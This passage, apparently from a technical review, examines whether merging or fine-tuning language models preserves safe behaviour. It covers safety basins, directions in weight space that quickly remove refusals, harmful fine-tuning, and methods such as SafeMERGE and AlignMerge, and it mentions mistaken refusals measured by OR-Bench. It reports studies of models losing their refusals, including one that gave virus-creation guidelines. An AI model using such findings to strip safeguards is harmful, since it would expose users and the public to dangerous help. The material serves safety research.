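The experiments with certified boxes come from continual learning, in which one network learns a series of tasks without keeping the old data. Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022) introduced InterContiNet, the main predecessor of locally invariant domains, in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*. After each task, InterContiNet starts from the widest box that fits inside the previous one and shrinks it until the worst-case accuracy reaches a chosen share of the accuracy the network just achieved. All later training must keep the weights inside this box.

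In a test on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, the network reached 95.3% accuracy on its first task. The guaranteed accuracy was 90.5% with the share set to 95%. With the share set to 5%, the guarantee fell below 5% even though the measured accuracy stayed above 90% throughout, so the worst case can be very pessimistic.

Wołczyk and colleagues also tested InterContiNet on MNIST, with a network of about 480,000 weights, and on CIFAR-10, with the older image model AlexNet. They divided each dataset into five tasks of two classes each. The table gives average accuracy after the last task, both when the network is told which task an image belongs to and when it isn't.

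| Test | Share of accuracy guaranteed | InterContiNet | Joint training on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, task known | 90% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| MNIST, task unknown, ten classes | 80% | 40.7% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, task known | 10% | 72.6% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-10, task unknown, ten classes | 10% | 19.1% | 82.7% |

On CIFAR-10 the guaranteed accuracy was at most 10%, no better than guessing, so these certificates are vacuous. On MNIST with ten classes the guarantee was strong, but the average accuracy was poor. The guarantee covers only what the network has already learned, and a small box of weights presumably limits how much more it can learn.

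InterContiNet's certificates also apply only to the training data. A later method, HINT, by Krukowski, Bielawska and colleagues (2024), trains a second network that turns low-dimensional boxes into boxes of weights, then intersects the low-dimensional boxes to obtain one model for all tasks. HINT performs much better than InterContiNet, but Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do not consider it strictly sound, because only a penalty, not a hard limit, keeps the second network from changing the boxes of earlier tasks.

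### Tests of locally invariant domains

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ran their method on similar tasks. For MNIST, they used a small network with two convolutional layers (about 1,800 weights) and one dense layer. When the network had to choose among all the digits seen so far, its measured accuracy was competitive with methods that offer no guarantee. InterContiNet's boxes often collapsed in the same tests. Learning two tasks took 43 seconds with the new method, 70 with InterContiNet and 16 with ordinary training.

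The guarantee can still make learning very hard. With an unmodified box, accuracy on a second MNIST task was 20%. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues then used some data from that task to decide which weights the box should leave free, and froze 82.5% of the weights. Accuracy rose to 73%, though it varied widely between runs. Someone planning a merge could do the same, because the other sources' task vectors are available before the search for a box begins.

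The CIFAR-10 experiments certified only the classifier on top of a pretrained ResNet-18. With a linear classifier, that is about 5,000 of more than 11 million weights. In the task of telling animals from vehicles, measured accuracy was consistently higher than that of the rival methods, but certified accuracy was lower than the rivals' measured accuracy. With ten classes, every method performed poorly.

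The tests with language models have the same structure. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect hate speech from fixed numerical representations of text, produced by models such as OpenAI's 3-large. They certified a box for the classifier's accuracy on one dataset, Jigsaw, and then trained the classifier within that box on five others. In another test, they took a classifier that labels English reviews as positive, neutral or negative and adapted it to other languages.

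In both tests, the certified accuracy on the original task was well above trivial, and the measured accuracy after the update was even higher. Accuracy on the new data sometimes fell slightly. In the language test, it was comparable to that of elastic weight consolidation, which uses Fisher information to discourage changes to important weights but provides no guarantee.

These are real guarantees, but they cover only a few thousand weights in a single layer, and the language models themselves stayed fixed. A single linear layer is also the easiest case for interval bounds, because with a fixed input the lowest and highest scores are exact and no errors build up between layers. A merge of language models changes weights throughout the network, so these results give little evidence about whether a useful box exists for it.

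### Large models and unwritten specifications

A layer's width alone can make the certified box small. Suppose a unit has 4,096 inputs, each equal to 1, and its output may fall by at most 5. If every weight can change by the same amount, that amount is at most 5/4,096, or about 0.0012. Changes of that size with random signs would typically shift the output by only 0.08, but the box also includes the case in which every change lowers the output.

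Interval arithmetic gives looser bounds in deeper networks, which affects the early layers most because their uncertainty passes through every later layer. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that in deep networks the early layers can become effectively frozen. Projecting a merge onto such a box would undo most of what the sources learned in those layers. Their method also assumes activation functions that never decrease, whereas many language models use GELU or SiLU, which dip slightly before they rise. This is a minor obstacle because a verifier can account for the bottom of the dip. Attention is harder to handle because it multiplies uncertain queries by uncertain keys in every layer.

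A better verifier would still need a specification. These experiments all certify accuracy on labelled examples, for which φ is easy to write down. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that publishers could use the method to preserve alignment when other people fine-tune their models. φ would then have to express "does not help with harmful requests" as a number that a program can bound for every model in the box. One such number is the probability that an answer opens with a refusal, but a model can open with a refusal and then comply. If another AI model judges the full answer instead, the proof has to cover every answer the model might write, and the judge's mistakes carry over into the proof.

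The data matter as much as the formula. In the earlier example with a rare condition t, both sources output x + t, but their average loses t. If t is 0 in all the data, the weights attached to it don't affect any bound, so the box can be arbitrarily wide in those directions. It can then contain both sources and their average, with a valid certificate that all three output exactly x on that data, even though the average fails when t is 1.

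## How far can a language model's weights move before it loses abilities?

Nobody has certified a useful region for all the weights of a large language model, so researchers have measured how far the weights can move by experiment. They change the weights by a known amount and score the altered model on a benchmark. Random changes do surprisingly little harm, but much smaller changes in particular directions can destroy a model's safe behaviour.

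### The safety basin

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of four open chat models, each with 7 to 8 billion weights, in random directions. They drew a random number for every weight, scaled each layer's numbers to the length of that layer's weight vector, and added α times the result to the weights, with α between −0.5 and 0.5. At each value of α, they gave the model 80 harmful requests and counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a failure.

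All four models kept refusing harmful requests until their weights had moved past some threshold, when refusals disappeared almost at once. Peng and colleagues call the region inside the threshold a safety basin. In one direction, Llama-2-7B-chat at α = −0.25 still solved a simple arithmetic problem but also gave guidelines for creating computer viruses. At α = 0.25 it refused to give them. At both ends of the range it wrote gibberish, which counts as a failure to refuse because it contains no refusal phrase. The basin had the same shape when responses were scored with a separate safety classifier.

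The VISAGE score is the average safety margin over random directions and distances, and a score of 100 would mean that no harmful request ever succeeds. Llama-2 scored 85.3 and Vicuna-7B scored 73.3. But Llama-2 was only slightly safer than Vicuna after both were fine-tuned on ten harmful examples. Of 520 harmful requests, 85.2% succeeded with Llama-2 and 89.2% with Vicuna.

### Basins for other abilities

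*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* extends these measurements to general knowledge, mathematics and coding in three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Each ability has its own basin. Adding random noise to each weight of Qwen2.5-7B left the safety score unchanged at a standard deviation of 0.001, and the knowledge and mathematics scores unchanged at 0.0015. Coding was more fragile, with its score falling from 88% to 80% at 0.003, 45% at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. In the Mistral model, the safety basin was much narrower than the one for general knowledge.

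Larger models also have wider basins. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion weights, had no clear basin, while the 32-billion version's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion version's. Peng and colleagues found a wider safety basin in Llama-2-13B than in Llama-2-7B.

However, Peng and colleagues saw capabilities decline gradually. The later paper attributes the difference to scoring. Scores based on the probability of the right answer change smoothly, while scores that mark a written answer right or wrong can stay constant until the answer changes. Suppose noise lowers a model's probability of refusing from 0.99 to 0.60. If the model always gives its most likely answer, it still refuses every time and its score doesn't change. If it samples its answers, it now complies 40% of the time.

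The paper applies the Clopper–Pearson bound to 100,000 random samples to check that the few directions it plots are typical. It concludes with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's safety score exactly unchanged at a noise scale of 0.01.

The scale is less certain than the percentage. The appendix describes testing directions only up to 0.003, and the model had already lost its ability to code at 0.006. So at 0.01, the model might still refuse harmful requests but be unable to write a working program.

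Some random changes to the weights even improve a model. Gan and Isola (2026) report in *Neural Thickets* that such improvements are common around large pretrained models and very rare around small ones. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search for improvements on 18 models, trying 300 random changes at several noise scales. It found changes that improved 12 of the models on school mathematics problems, but none that improved any model on the three behaviours that depended on the narrowest regions of weights. The fact that one ability survives large weight changes is therefore poor evidence that another will.

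### The worst direction

The basin paper also used gradient-based optimisation to search for the direction that raises the loss most for a given distance. In the direction it found, every ability was already at its worst score at the shortest distance tested.

Fine-tuning directions lie between these extremes. Moving Qwen2.5-7B towards its official long-context version, Qwen2.5-7B-1M, was about as harmless as moving it at random. The basin was narrower in the direction of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. When the model was moved in the direction of ten training steps on harmful requests, it quickly lost its safety but kept its knowledge, mathematics and coding abilities. Training on deliberately insecure code also gave a much narrower safety basin than training on secure code, but there was no such difference for general knowledge.

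The paper lists how far several kinds of training move the weights. For comparison, adding random noise of 0.003 to each of 7 billion weights moves them a distance of 0.003 · √7,000,000,000, or about 251.

| Change | Distance |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on harmful requests | 0.071 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on Alpaca with a low learning rate | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on Alpaca with a higher learning rate | 3.14 |
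| Between Qwen2.5-7B's base and chat versions | 25.98 |
| From Qwen2.5-7B to its long-context version | 152.06 |
| From Qwen2.5-Math-7B to DeepSeek's distilled version | 358.99 |
| Between Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,820.83 |

The paper treats 251 as the size of the basin and concludes that common fine-tuning stays inside it. By that measure, the run on harmful requests also stays inside, only about 1/3,500 of the way from the starting point to the edge. Staying within this distance therefore can't show that a model is safe.

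The paper also argues that random noise gives an upper limit on the damage from benign fine-tuning, because training meant to improve a model should hurt it less than noise does. Its own experiment with a small GPT-2 model contradicts this at equal distances. Random noise of length 394 raised the loss on the original training text from 3.05 to 7.41, while fine-tuning on C4, a collection of ordinary web text, raised it to 8.53 after it had moved the weights only 3.9.

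The researchers widened the basin by adding noise to the weights during pretraining, and the same two moves then raised the loss to only 3.52 and 6.69. But even in this model, fine-tuning did more damage than noise that moved the weights a hundred times as far.

### Why random moves do so little damage

A random move in billions of dimensions covers very little distance along any given direction, because its length is spread over all of them. The typical distance along one chosen direction is the total length divided by √d, where d is the number of weights. For a random move of length 251 in a model with 7 billion weights, that is 251/83,666, or about 0.003.

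Suppose the outputs depend on only one direction in weight space, with Fisher information λ. Moving the weights a distance r along that direction gives a KL divergence of about ½λr², by the earlier approximation. Moving them the same distance in a random direction gives an expected KL divergence of about ½λr²/d, where d is the number of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is 7 billion times smaller. Real models are sensitive to more than one direction, but the same reasoning applies if the sensitive directions are a tiny share of the total.

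Refusals seem to be sensitive to changes in only a few directions in the weights. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimated Fisher information separately for refusals and for science questions. Among the 64 most sensitive directions in each block of weights, the most sensitive one accounted for 49% of the total for refusals and 27% for science questions.

Which weights change also matters. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ranked weights by multiplying the slope of a safety score with respect to each weight by how much that weight would typically vary. In Llama3-8B, adding random noise to the top 1% of weights raised the rate of harmful answers from 15.3% to 59.1%, while adding it to a random 1% raised the rate only to 15.6%. Noise in the top 0.1% raised the rate to 42.4%,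 compared with 16.5% for noise in a random 5%.

Sensitivity can also change as the weights move, so measuring it only at the starting point can miss a later loss of abilities. Guo and colleagues found that safety training had lowered the largest Fisher values for refusals by a factor of about 100 in most layers, which made refusals appear insensitive to small weight changes. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, such models went from almost no harmful answers to as many as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. In one set of weights in the last layer, the largest Fisher value for refusals had risen 11.2-fold.

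### A narrow basin

*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a model's weights can move in each of two directions before the model becomes unsafe. The alignment direction runs from a model's base version to its safety-trained version, and the harmful direction comes from fine-tuning on harmful examples. The distances are relative, so they can't be compared with the absolute lengths above.

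| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

Yang and colleagues call this shape a narrow safety basin. They also found that the harmful direction is almost orthogonal to the alignment direction. Only a small part of the orthogonal space is dangerous, though, so they go too far in treating orthogonal movement in general as dangerous. In a space with so many dimensions, almost every direction is nearly orthogonal to the alignment direction, including the random ones that Peng and colleagues found harmless.

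Their fine-tuning method, AsFT, adds a penalty on the part of the weight change that is orthogonal to the alignment direction:

total loss = task loss + λ · ‖orthogonal part of the change‖²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. After ordinary fine-tuning to classify news articles, on 1,000 examples of which a tenth were harmful, Llama-2 gave unsafe answers to 17.6% of new harmful requests. AsFT reduced this to 4.0% and kept classification accuracy at 84.3%. When the task was school mathematics, AsFT reduced unsafe answers from 56.0% to 14.4%.

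AsFT penalises movement in nearly all directions, which also keeps the weights close to where they started, so some of its benefit may come from moving the weights less rather than from moving them in better directions. Penalising movement along the alignment direction instead did not reduce unsafe answers, but that result doesn't rule out this explanation, because that penalty leaves almost all movement free. AsFT also sets no hard limit on how far the weights can move, so it cannot guarantee that they stay in the basin.

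### A guarantee from adding noise

The basin paper does derive a bound that holds in every direction, including the worst. It uses randomized smoothing, a technique that researchers developed to protect classifiers against manipulated inputs. Here the noise goes into the weights. Let S(θ) be a benchmark score between 0 and 1, and let G(θ) be its average after adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. For any new weights θ′,

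G(θ′) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(G(θ)) − ‖θ′ − θ‖/σ )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The argument runs as follows:

1. Adding noise turns the weight vector into a cloud of possible models, and G is the cloud's average score.
2. Moving the weights by a distance r shifts the cloud by r without changing its shape. If r is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap.
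3. In the worst case, a flat boundary perpendicular to the move separates models that score 1 from models that score 0. If G(θ) = 0.9, the centre of the old cloud is 1.28σ inside the good side.
4. The move brings the centre closer to the boundary by r. The share of the new cloud on the good side is then Φ(1.28 − r/σ).

With σ = 0.01, a score of 0.9 therefore cannot fall below 0.61 after the weights move by 0.01, or below 0.24 after they move by 0.02. The bound doesn't require a smoothness constant β or any assumption about how the new weights were produced, so it would hold for a merge that includes a malicious source.

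But the guarantee covers only tiny moves. Changing each of 7 billion weights by just 0.0001 moves the model a distance of 8.4, or about 840σ, where the guaranteed score is practically zero. Guaranteeing even 0.5 at that distance would require noise of about 6.5 per weight, a thousand times the level at which Qwen2.5-7B lost all its coding ability. The paper lists 0.01 as the radius of its guaranteed region, and every fine-tuning run in its table moved the weights farther than that. Even at that radius, the guaranteed score is 0.02 for a starting score of 0.9 and the table's σ of 0.003.

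The bound also applies to the noise-averaged score G, not to the merged model's own score. If the merged model performs badly but most models with nearby weights perform well, its noisy versions can score well on average even though the merge fails. Relying on the guarantee would mean adding fresh noise to the merged weights and using the noisy model, and even then the guarantee covers only the average over draws. The paper gives a further theorem for single draws, but it requires S to change at a limited rate as the weights move, which excludes any score that jumps when an answer flips from right to wrong.

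### Direction and distance in a merge

No single distance threshold can separate safe merges from unsafe ones. Any threshold low enough to exclude the harmful run at 0.071 would also exclude both Alpaca runs and the long-context version at 152. Similarly, a merge that moves Llama-2 by 0.05 along the alignment direction stays in its narrow basin, while one that moves it only 0.02 along the harmful direction leaves the basin.

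Distance can be weighted by curvature instead. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, define a trust region for a weight change Δ as

√(ΔᵀHΔ) ≤ r

where H is the Hessian of the loss on data whose performance should be preserved. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another, moves of length 1 count as 10 and 0.1. Their method uses this geometry to make a fine-tuned model safer without damaging its other abilities. On Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the VISAGE score from 21.1 after ordinary fine-tuning to 56.1. In practice they approximate H and replace the hard limit with step-size controls.

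A more direct check is to measure safety along the merge itself. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) defines directional sensitivity as the change in a safety score per unit of movement along a chosen direction V:

[ Safety(θ₀ + (α + δ)V) − Safety(θ₀ + (α − δ)V) ] / 2δ

Suppose V is the step from a source model to the merged model, and α is the fraction of that step applied. If the model refuses 98% of harmful requests at α = 0.4 and 90% at α = 0.6, the sensitivity at the midpoint is −0.08/0.2 = −0.4. At that rate, the refusal rate would fall to 74% at α = 1. But safety basins have sharp edges, as *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) also stresses. The slope can be zero at one point and the refusal rate can collapse at the next, so a tester also has to run the final merged weights.

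## Does safe behaviour survive when honest models are merged?

A bound on a merged model's loss applies only to the data used to compute it, which are usually examples of the source models' own tasks. A mathematics dataset contains no requests for help with a crime, so a proof that the mathematics loss stays low does not limit how the merged model answers such requests, even if every supplier is honest. Adding a few harmful requests to the data hardly helps if the measure is an average, because the average KL divergence can be tiny even when the divergence on rare prompts is large, as in the earlier backdoor example.

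For a control test in *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026), researchers deliberately altered a small part of a Qwen model's weights linked to refusals. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 20% to 64%, while accuracy fell only from 80% to 79% on school mathematics and from 74% to 73% on general knowledge. A developer who checked only those two accuracy scores would have seen little sign that the model had become less safe.

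### What happens in ordinary merges

In a 2024 paper subtitled *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud and colleagues tested popular merging methods on language models and found that the merged models acquired misalignment from their sources along with expertise. Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025) summarise this finding in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, saying that one misaligned source can dominate the merged model's safety behaviour while the merged model's task scores barely change. Hammoud and colleagues' remedy was to use safety data when choosing the merging weights.

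Roy and colleagues also cite the paper for the stronger claim that a merge can be misaligned even if every source model is safe. That doesn't follow from the effect of one bad model, and merging safe models doesn't always produce a misaligned one. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026), ten pairwise merges of five task models built on aligned Llama-2 models complied with almost no plainly worded harmful requests.

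Honest models are often unsafe before they are merged. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-2-7B on school mathematics problems. Its rate of harmful answers on DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests, rose from 5.0% to 27.8%, although the training data had nothing to do with harm. Someone who merges several such models may blame the merging method for damage caused by fine-tuning.

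Safety consists of several behaviours, and a merge can keep one and lose another. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of the small model Gemma-3-1B, one to rate how harmful a request is and the other to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. When they merged the two using four methods, the merged models still refused 81% to 85% of jailbreaks but rated harm with at most 12.9% accuracy.

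The two task vectors were almost orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so Choudhary and colleagues rule out strongly opposed directions as the cause. They point instead to the size of the refusal vector, which was larger in every layer. Merging methods that are sensitive to size favour the larger change. TIES, for example, discards the smaller of two opposed changes.

A test of refusals alone would have missed this failure, and it would also miss a model that refuses too much. Song and Zheng write that a merge in medicine has to preserve several properties, including factual accuracy and appropriate uncertainty, and they call this an open challenge.

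### Merging back towards the aligned model

Merging can also repair safety. If fine-tuning an aligned model has weakened its refusals, a developer can average the fine-tuned weights with the original ones:

θₘ = αθ_fine-tuned + (1 − α)θ_original

This is task arithmetic with one source, where the aligned original is the base and α is the scaling factor λ. The merge undoes part of the fine-tuning. It works well if refusals return before the new skill disappears, which is plausible, though not guaranteed, when the original lies inside a safety basin and the fine-tuned model lies just outside it.

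Djuhera and colleagues tested this pre- and post-tuning merge, under the name RESTA-Instruct, alongside their own method, SafeMERGE. Each cell gives accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K) followed by the rate of harmful answers on DirectHarm, both in per cent:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on mathematics | Merged with the original | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 22.7 / 5.0 | 27.4 / 27.8 | 25.9 / 9.5 | 27.0 / 7.5 |
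| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8 / 11.3 | 78.2 / 28.3 | 77.1 / 13.5 | 78.5 / 8.8 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 58.4 / 18.2 | 70.1 / 25.3 | 69.3 / 17.4 | 72.9 / 8.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.6 / 14.2 | 77.0 / 22.1 | 65.7 / 17.7 | 78.4 / 10.1 |

The plain merge made every model safer than its fine-tuned version, but the loss in accuracy varied a lot. Qwen-2 kept 93% of the accuracy it had gained from fine-tuning, while Qwen-2.5 kept only half and was still less safe than the original model.

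Subtracting a harmful task vector, the other simple repair, preserved less skill. It reduced Qwen-2.5's harmful answers only to 18.3% and lowered its mathematics accuracy to 56.3%, which erased nearly all of the gain. Song and Zheng describe the same dilemma in removing bias, where aggressive subtraction often damages fluency and task performance, while cautious merging may not remove enough bias.

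Safety also depends on which original model goes into the merge. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, by Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues, presents MergeAlign, a method that interpolates between the changes that made a model a domain expert and the changes that aligned it. The paper reports safer experts that keep their usefulness. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) instead merged two instruction-tuned models back towards their untuned base models. Scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic output, fell towards the base models' level of roughly 43% to 60%, while scores for hazardous knowledge barely changed.

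*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* argues that such a merge is inherently at least as safe as the base model. The measurements fit that claim, but it is not guaranteed in general. In the earlier two-weight example, the averaged model refused less often than either source model.

### SafeMERGE's layer-by-layer rule

SafeMERGE tries to avoid the loss of skill by repairing only the layers that seem to need it. Djuhera and colleagues first train a separate "safe" adapter on up to 2,500 harmful requests with safe answers. For each layer, the method then works as follows:

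1. Subtract the weights of the unaligned base model from those of the aligned chat model. The result, V, records what alignment changed in that layer.
2. Build the matrix C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, which maps any update onto the directions that V covers.
3. Compute ρ, the cosine similarity between the fine-tuning update ΔW and its image CΔW.
4. If ρ is below a threshold, replace the update with αΔW + (1 − α)ΔW_safe, where ΔW_safe is the safe adapter's update. Otherwise leave the layer alone.

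For example, suppose a layer has one input and two outputs, and alignment changed only the weight to the first output, so V = (2, 0). A fine-tuning update of (3, 4) maps to (6, 0). The cosine between these two vectors is 0.6, so the layer fails a threshold of 0.7. If α = 0.7 and the safe update is (1, 0), the repaired update is (2.4, 2.8).

The best thresholds were between 0.65 and 0.75, and SafeMERGE changed only 28 to 34 adapter layers per model. As the table shows, the repaired models kept at least 98% of their fine-tuned accuracy on mathematics, and all four gave fewer harmful answers than with the plain merge. Three were also safer than their originals. The safe adapter adds new safety training, so SafeMERGE does more than restore the original safety.

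Choosing layers by direction was essential. When Djuhera and colleagues instead selected layers by how far the weights had moved, Llama-3.1's mathematics accuracy fell to 42.1%, and its rate of harmful answers fell only to 17.4%. This agrees with earlier evidence that distance is a poor guide to safety.

The cosine test cannot detect updates that oppose the safety direction, although Djuhera and colleagues describe it as catching both orthogonal and opposed updates. Reversing the sign of ΔW also reverses the sign of CΔW, so the cosine between them stays the same. In the example, an update of (−2, 0) cancels everything that alignment did to the layer, yet its cosine is 1, the best possible score. Ordinary mathematics training is unlikely to produce such an update in every layer, which may be why the rule works in these tests, but a high score does not rule one out.

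### Merging models or mixing data?

A developer who controls the training can add safety examples to the fine-tuning data instead of repairing the model afterwards. In the mathematics tests by Djuhera and colleagues, this reduced the share of harmful answers to between 7.5% and 13.7%. SafeMERGE matched this method on Llama-2 and did better on the other three models.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, made a broader comparison, with helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as separate goals. (They are a different group from the one behind AsFT.) Starting from instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, they trained five models on preference data for different goals or pairs of goals, and merged them by twelve existing methods. For data mixing, they trained a single model on all the datasets, using three ways to set the proportions or filter out conflicting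 examples. The overall score is the average percentage gain over the starting model on the three goals:

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Best data mixing | 10.2% | 1.5% |
| Plain average | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| TIES | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| TSVM | 13.0% | 2.5% |
| RESM | 15.0% | 3.4% |

TSVM splits each layer's task vector into its main directions and removes the overlap between models before adding them. RESM, the new method, also adjusts how many directions to keep and how much weight to give each model in each layer. Yang and colleagues conclude that merging works better than data mixing, but this depends heavily on the method. Of the twelve existing methods, only three beat the best data mix on Llama-3 and three on Mistral, and only TSVM did so on both.

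The harmlessness score averages Salad-Bench, which measures safety, and OR-Bench, which measures whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests. RESM raised Llama-3's OR-Bench score from 27.0 to 69.3, while the Salad-Bench score fell from 91.2 to 89.9. More than three quarters of RESM's overall gain on Llama-3 comes from harmlessness, so most of that gain reflects fewer mistaken refusals rather than better protection against harmful requests. On Mistral, both scores rose by about six points.

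RESM improved honesty by 8.8% on Llama-3, but on Mistral every merge scored below the starting model's 62.2 for honesty. The best data mix came closest to that score, at 62.1.

### AlignMerge: three terms

These repairs leave safety to be measured once the merge is done. AlignMerge, the method proposed by Roy and colleagues, puts safety into the formula that defines the merge. Let θ₀ be an aligned, instruction-tuned model, τₖ the task vector of source k relative to it, and δ the change that the merge makes to θ₀. AlignMerge looks for the δ that minimises

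Σ λₖ (δ − τₖ)ᵀG(δ − τₖ) + a · δ_AᵀF_Aδ_A + b · [ max(0, A_min − A(θ₀ + δ)) ]²

The three terms measure closeness to the sources, movement in directions that affect alignment, and any shortfall below a required alignment score. The constants a and b set the strength of the two safety terms.

In the closeness term, G is the Fisher matrix of θ₀ on ordinary task data, and the λₖ are positive weights that add up to 1. On its own, this term reduces to something familiar. Setting its gradient to zero gives

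2G(δ − Σ λₖτₖ) = 0

and since G is invertible it cancels, leaving δ = Σ λₖτₖ. That is the ordinary weighted average. Roy and colleagues derive this themselves, but call the result a Fisher–Rao barycenter. Fisher merging gives a different answer only because every source brings its own Fisher matrix. In the earlier example with source weights of 1 and 3, Fisher merging gave 1.2. The closeness term with equal λₖ gives 2, whatever G is.

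AlignMerge's weights λₖ favour safer sources because they depend on each source's alignment score A, not because of the geometry. Each weight is proportional to e^(γA), so with γ = 5, sources scoring 0.78 and 0.55 would get weights of 0.76 and 0.24.

The alignment penalty protects a set of directions. To find them, Roy and colleagues compute a second Fisher matrix, F_A, at θ₀ from safety prompts and their answers, and keep the few directions in which F_A is largest. These directions span the alignment subspace, and δ_A is the part of δ that lies in it.

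Suppose a model has two weights, the average of the task vectors is (0.6, 0.5), and F_A is 4 for the first weight and 0 for the second. With G = 1 for both weights and a = 1, the merge moves the first weight by 0.6/(1 + 4) = 0.12 and the second by the full 0.5. Because G no longer cancels, raising it to 9 for the first weight, meaning that ordinary tasks also depend on that weight, increases the first weight's movement to 9 · 0.6/(9 + 4), or about 0.42. The protection is therefore weakest where safety and skill depend on the same weights.

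In the budget term, A is the Alignment Quality Index (AQI), which measures how cleanly the model's internal representations of safe and unsafe examples form separate clusters. The required score A_min is a fraction ρ of the original model's score. If the original model θ₀ scores 0.90 and ρ = 0.95, A_min is 0.855. A merge that scores 0.87 gets no penalty, and one that scores 0.84 gets a penalty of b · 0.015², or 0.000225 · b.

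### Results on LLaMA-3 8B

Roy and colleagues merged an instruction-tuned model, a model trained specially for safety, and one or two specialists. These are some of their results for LLaMA-3 8B:

| Model or method | AQI | Toxicity rate | Budget violated | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model | 0.62 | 18.4% | 0% | 73.5 |
| Safety model | 0.78 | 6.1% | 0% | 69.2 |
| Better specialist | 0.57 | 24.1% | 17.8% | 80.3 |
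| Plain average | 0.59 | 22.7% | 27.6% | 78.4 |
| Fisher merging | 0.65 | 19.2% | 18.7% | 78.9 |
| SafeMERGE | 0.72 | 11.8% | 9.8% | 77.4 |
| MergeAlign | 0.73 | 10.5% | 8.7% | 78.0 |
| AlignMerge | 0.77 | 8.3% | 3.2% | 79.6 |
| AlignMerge without alignment penalty | 0.70 | 14.7% | 14.9% | 79.1 |
| AlignMerge without budget term | 0.71 | 13.9% | 16.8% | 79.0 |

AlignMerge came close to the safety model on toxicity and to the specialist on reasoning. Removing either safety term made it clearly more toxic. Across four other model families, the methods ranked in the same order on average, with toxicity rates of 8.9% for AlignMerge and 23.4% for plain weight averaging.

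The lead over SafeMERGE and MergeAlign is less certain. Roy and colleagues attribute MergeAlign to Hammoud and colleagues and say it tunes merging weights on synthetic safety data, but Thakkar and colleagues developed MergeAlign, and it interpolates between domain and alignment changes. Roy and colleagues also say SafeMERGE compares each layer's update with the safe model's and keeps one or the other whole, which is a cruder rule than the published one. If they ran the methods as they describe them, the table doesn't show how the originals would have performed.

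The result without the budget term is also hard to reconcile with the formula. Since ρ is at most 1, the budget can't exceed the instruction-tuned model's score of 0.62. The merge scored 0.71 without the budget term, so the term would have been zero for that merge and restoring it shouldn't have changed anything. Yet the full method scored 0.77. The experiments presumably used a stricter budget than the one defined.

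### Why a soft penalty is not an invariant

Roy and colleagues call alignment under AlignMerge an "invariant", and in their conclusion a "hard" one. An invariant is a property that no permitted merge can change. The budget fails in 3.2% of cases, so it is not invariant, and such failures can be expected from the mathematics.

The budget term is a squared shortfall, so its slope is zero at the boundary. Suppose that near the boundary, giving up some alignment score lowers the other two terms by 0.1 per unit of score. A shortfall of v then lowers those terms by 0.1v and adds bv² to the budget term, so the total is lowest at v = 0.05/b. The merge ends up 0.05 below the budget with b = 1 and 0.005 below with b = 10. A larger b shrinks the shortfall but never removes it. The alignment penalty also reduces how far a weight moves without stopping it, and in the two-weight example it cut the move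 from 0.6 to 0.12. If refusals collapse once that weight has moved by 0.1, as they might at the edge of a narrow basin, the penalised merge still loses them.

Even a strict limit would apply only to AQI, and a model whose representations separate safe from unsafe requests may still answer the unsafe ones. The Gemma merges by Choudhary and colleagues showed the opposite mismatch, refusing jailbreaks but failing to rate harm. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that a rare but catastrophic jailbreak may hardly disturb the clusters, and that their safety prompts are mostly single questions in English.

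The alignment subspace has similar gaps. It omits every direction that the safety prompts don't exercise and every direction in which F_A is small. Guo and colleagues found that sensitivity can return as the weights move, so a small value at θ₀ is weak evidence that a direction is harmless.

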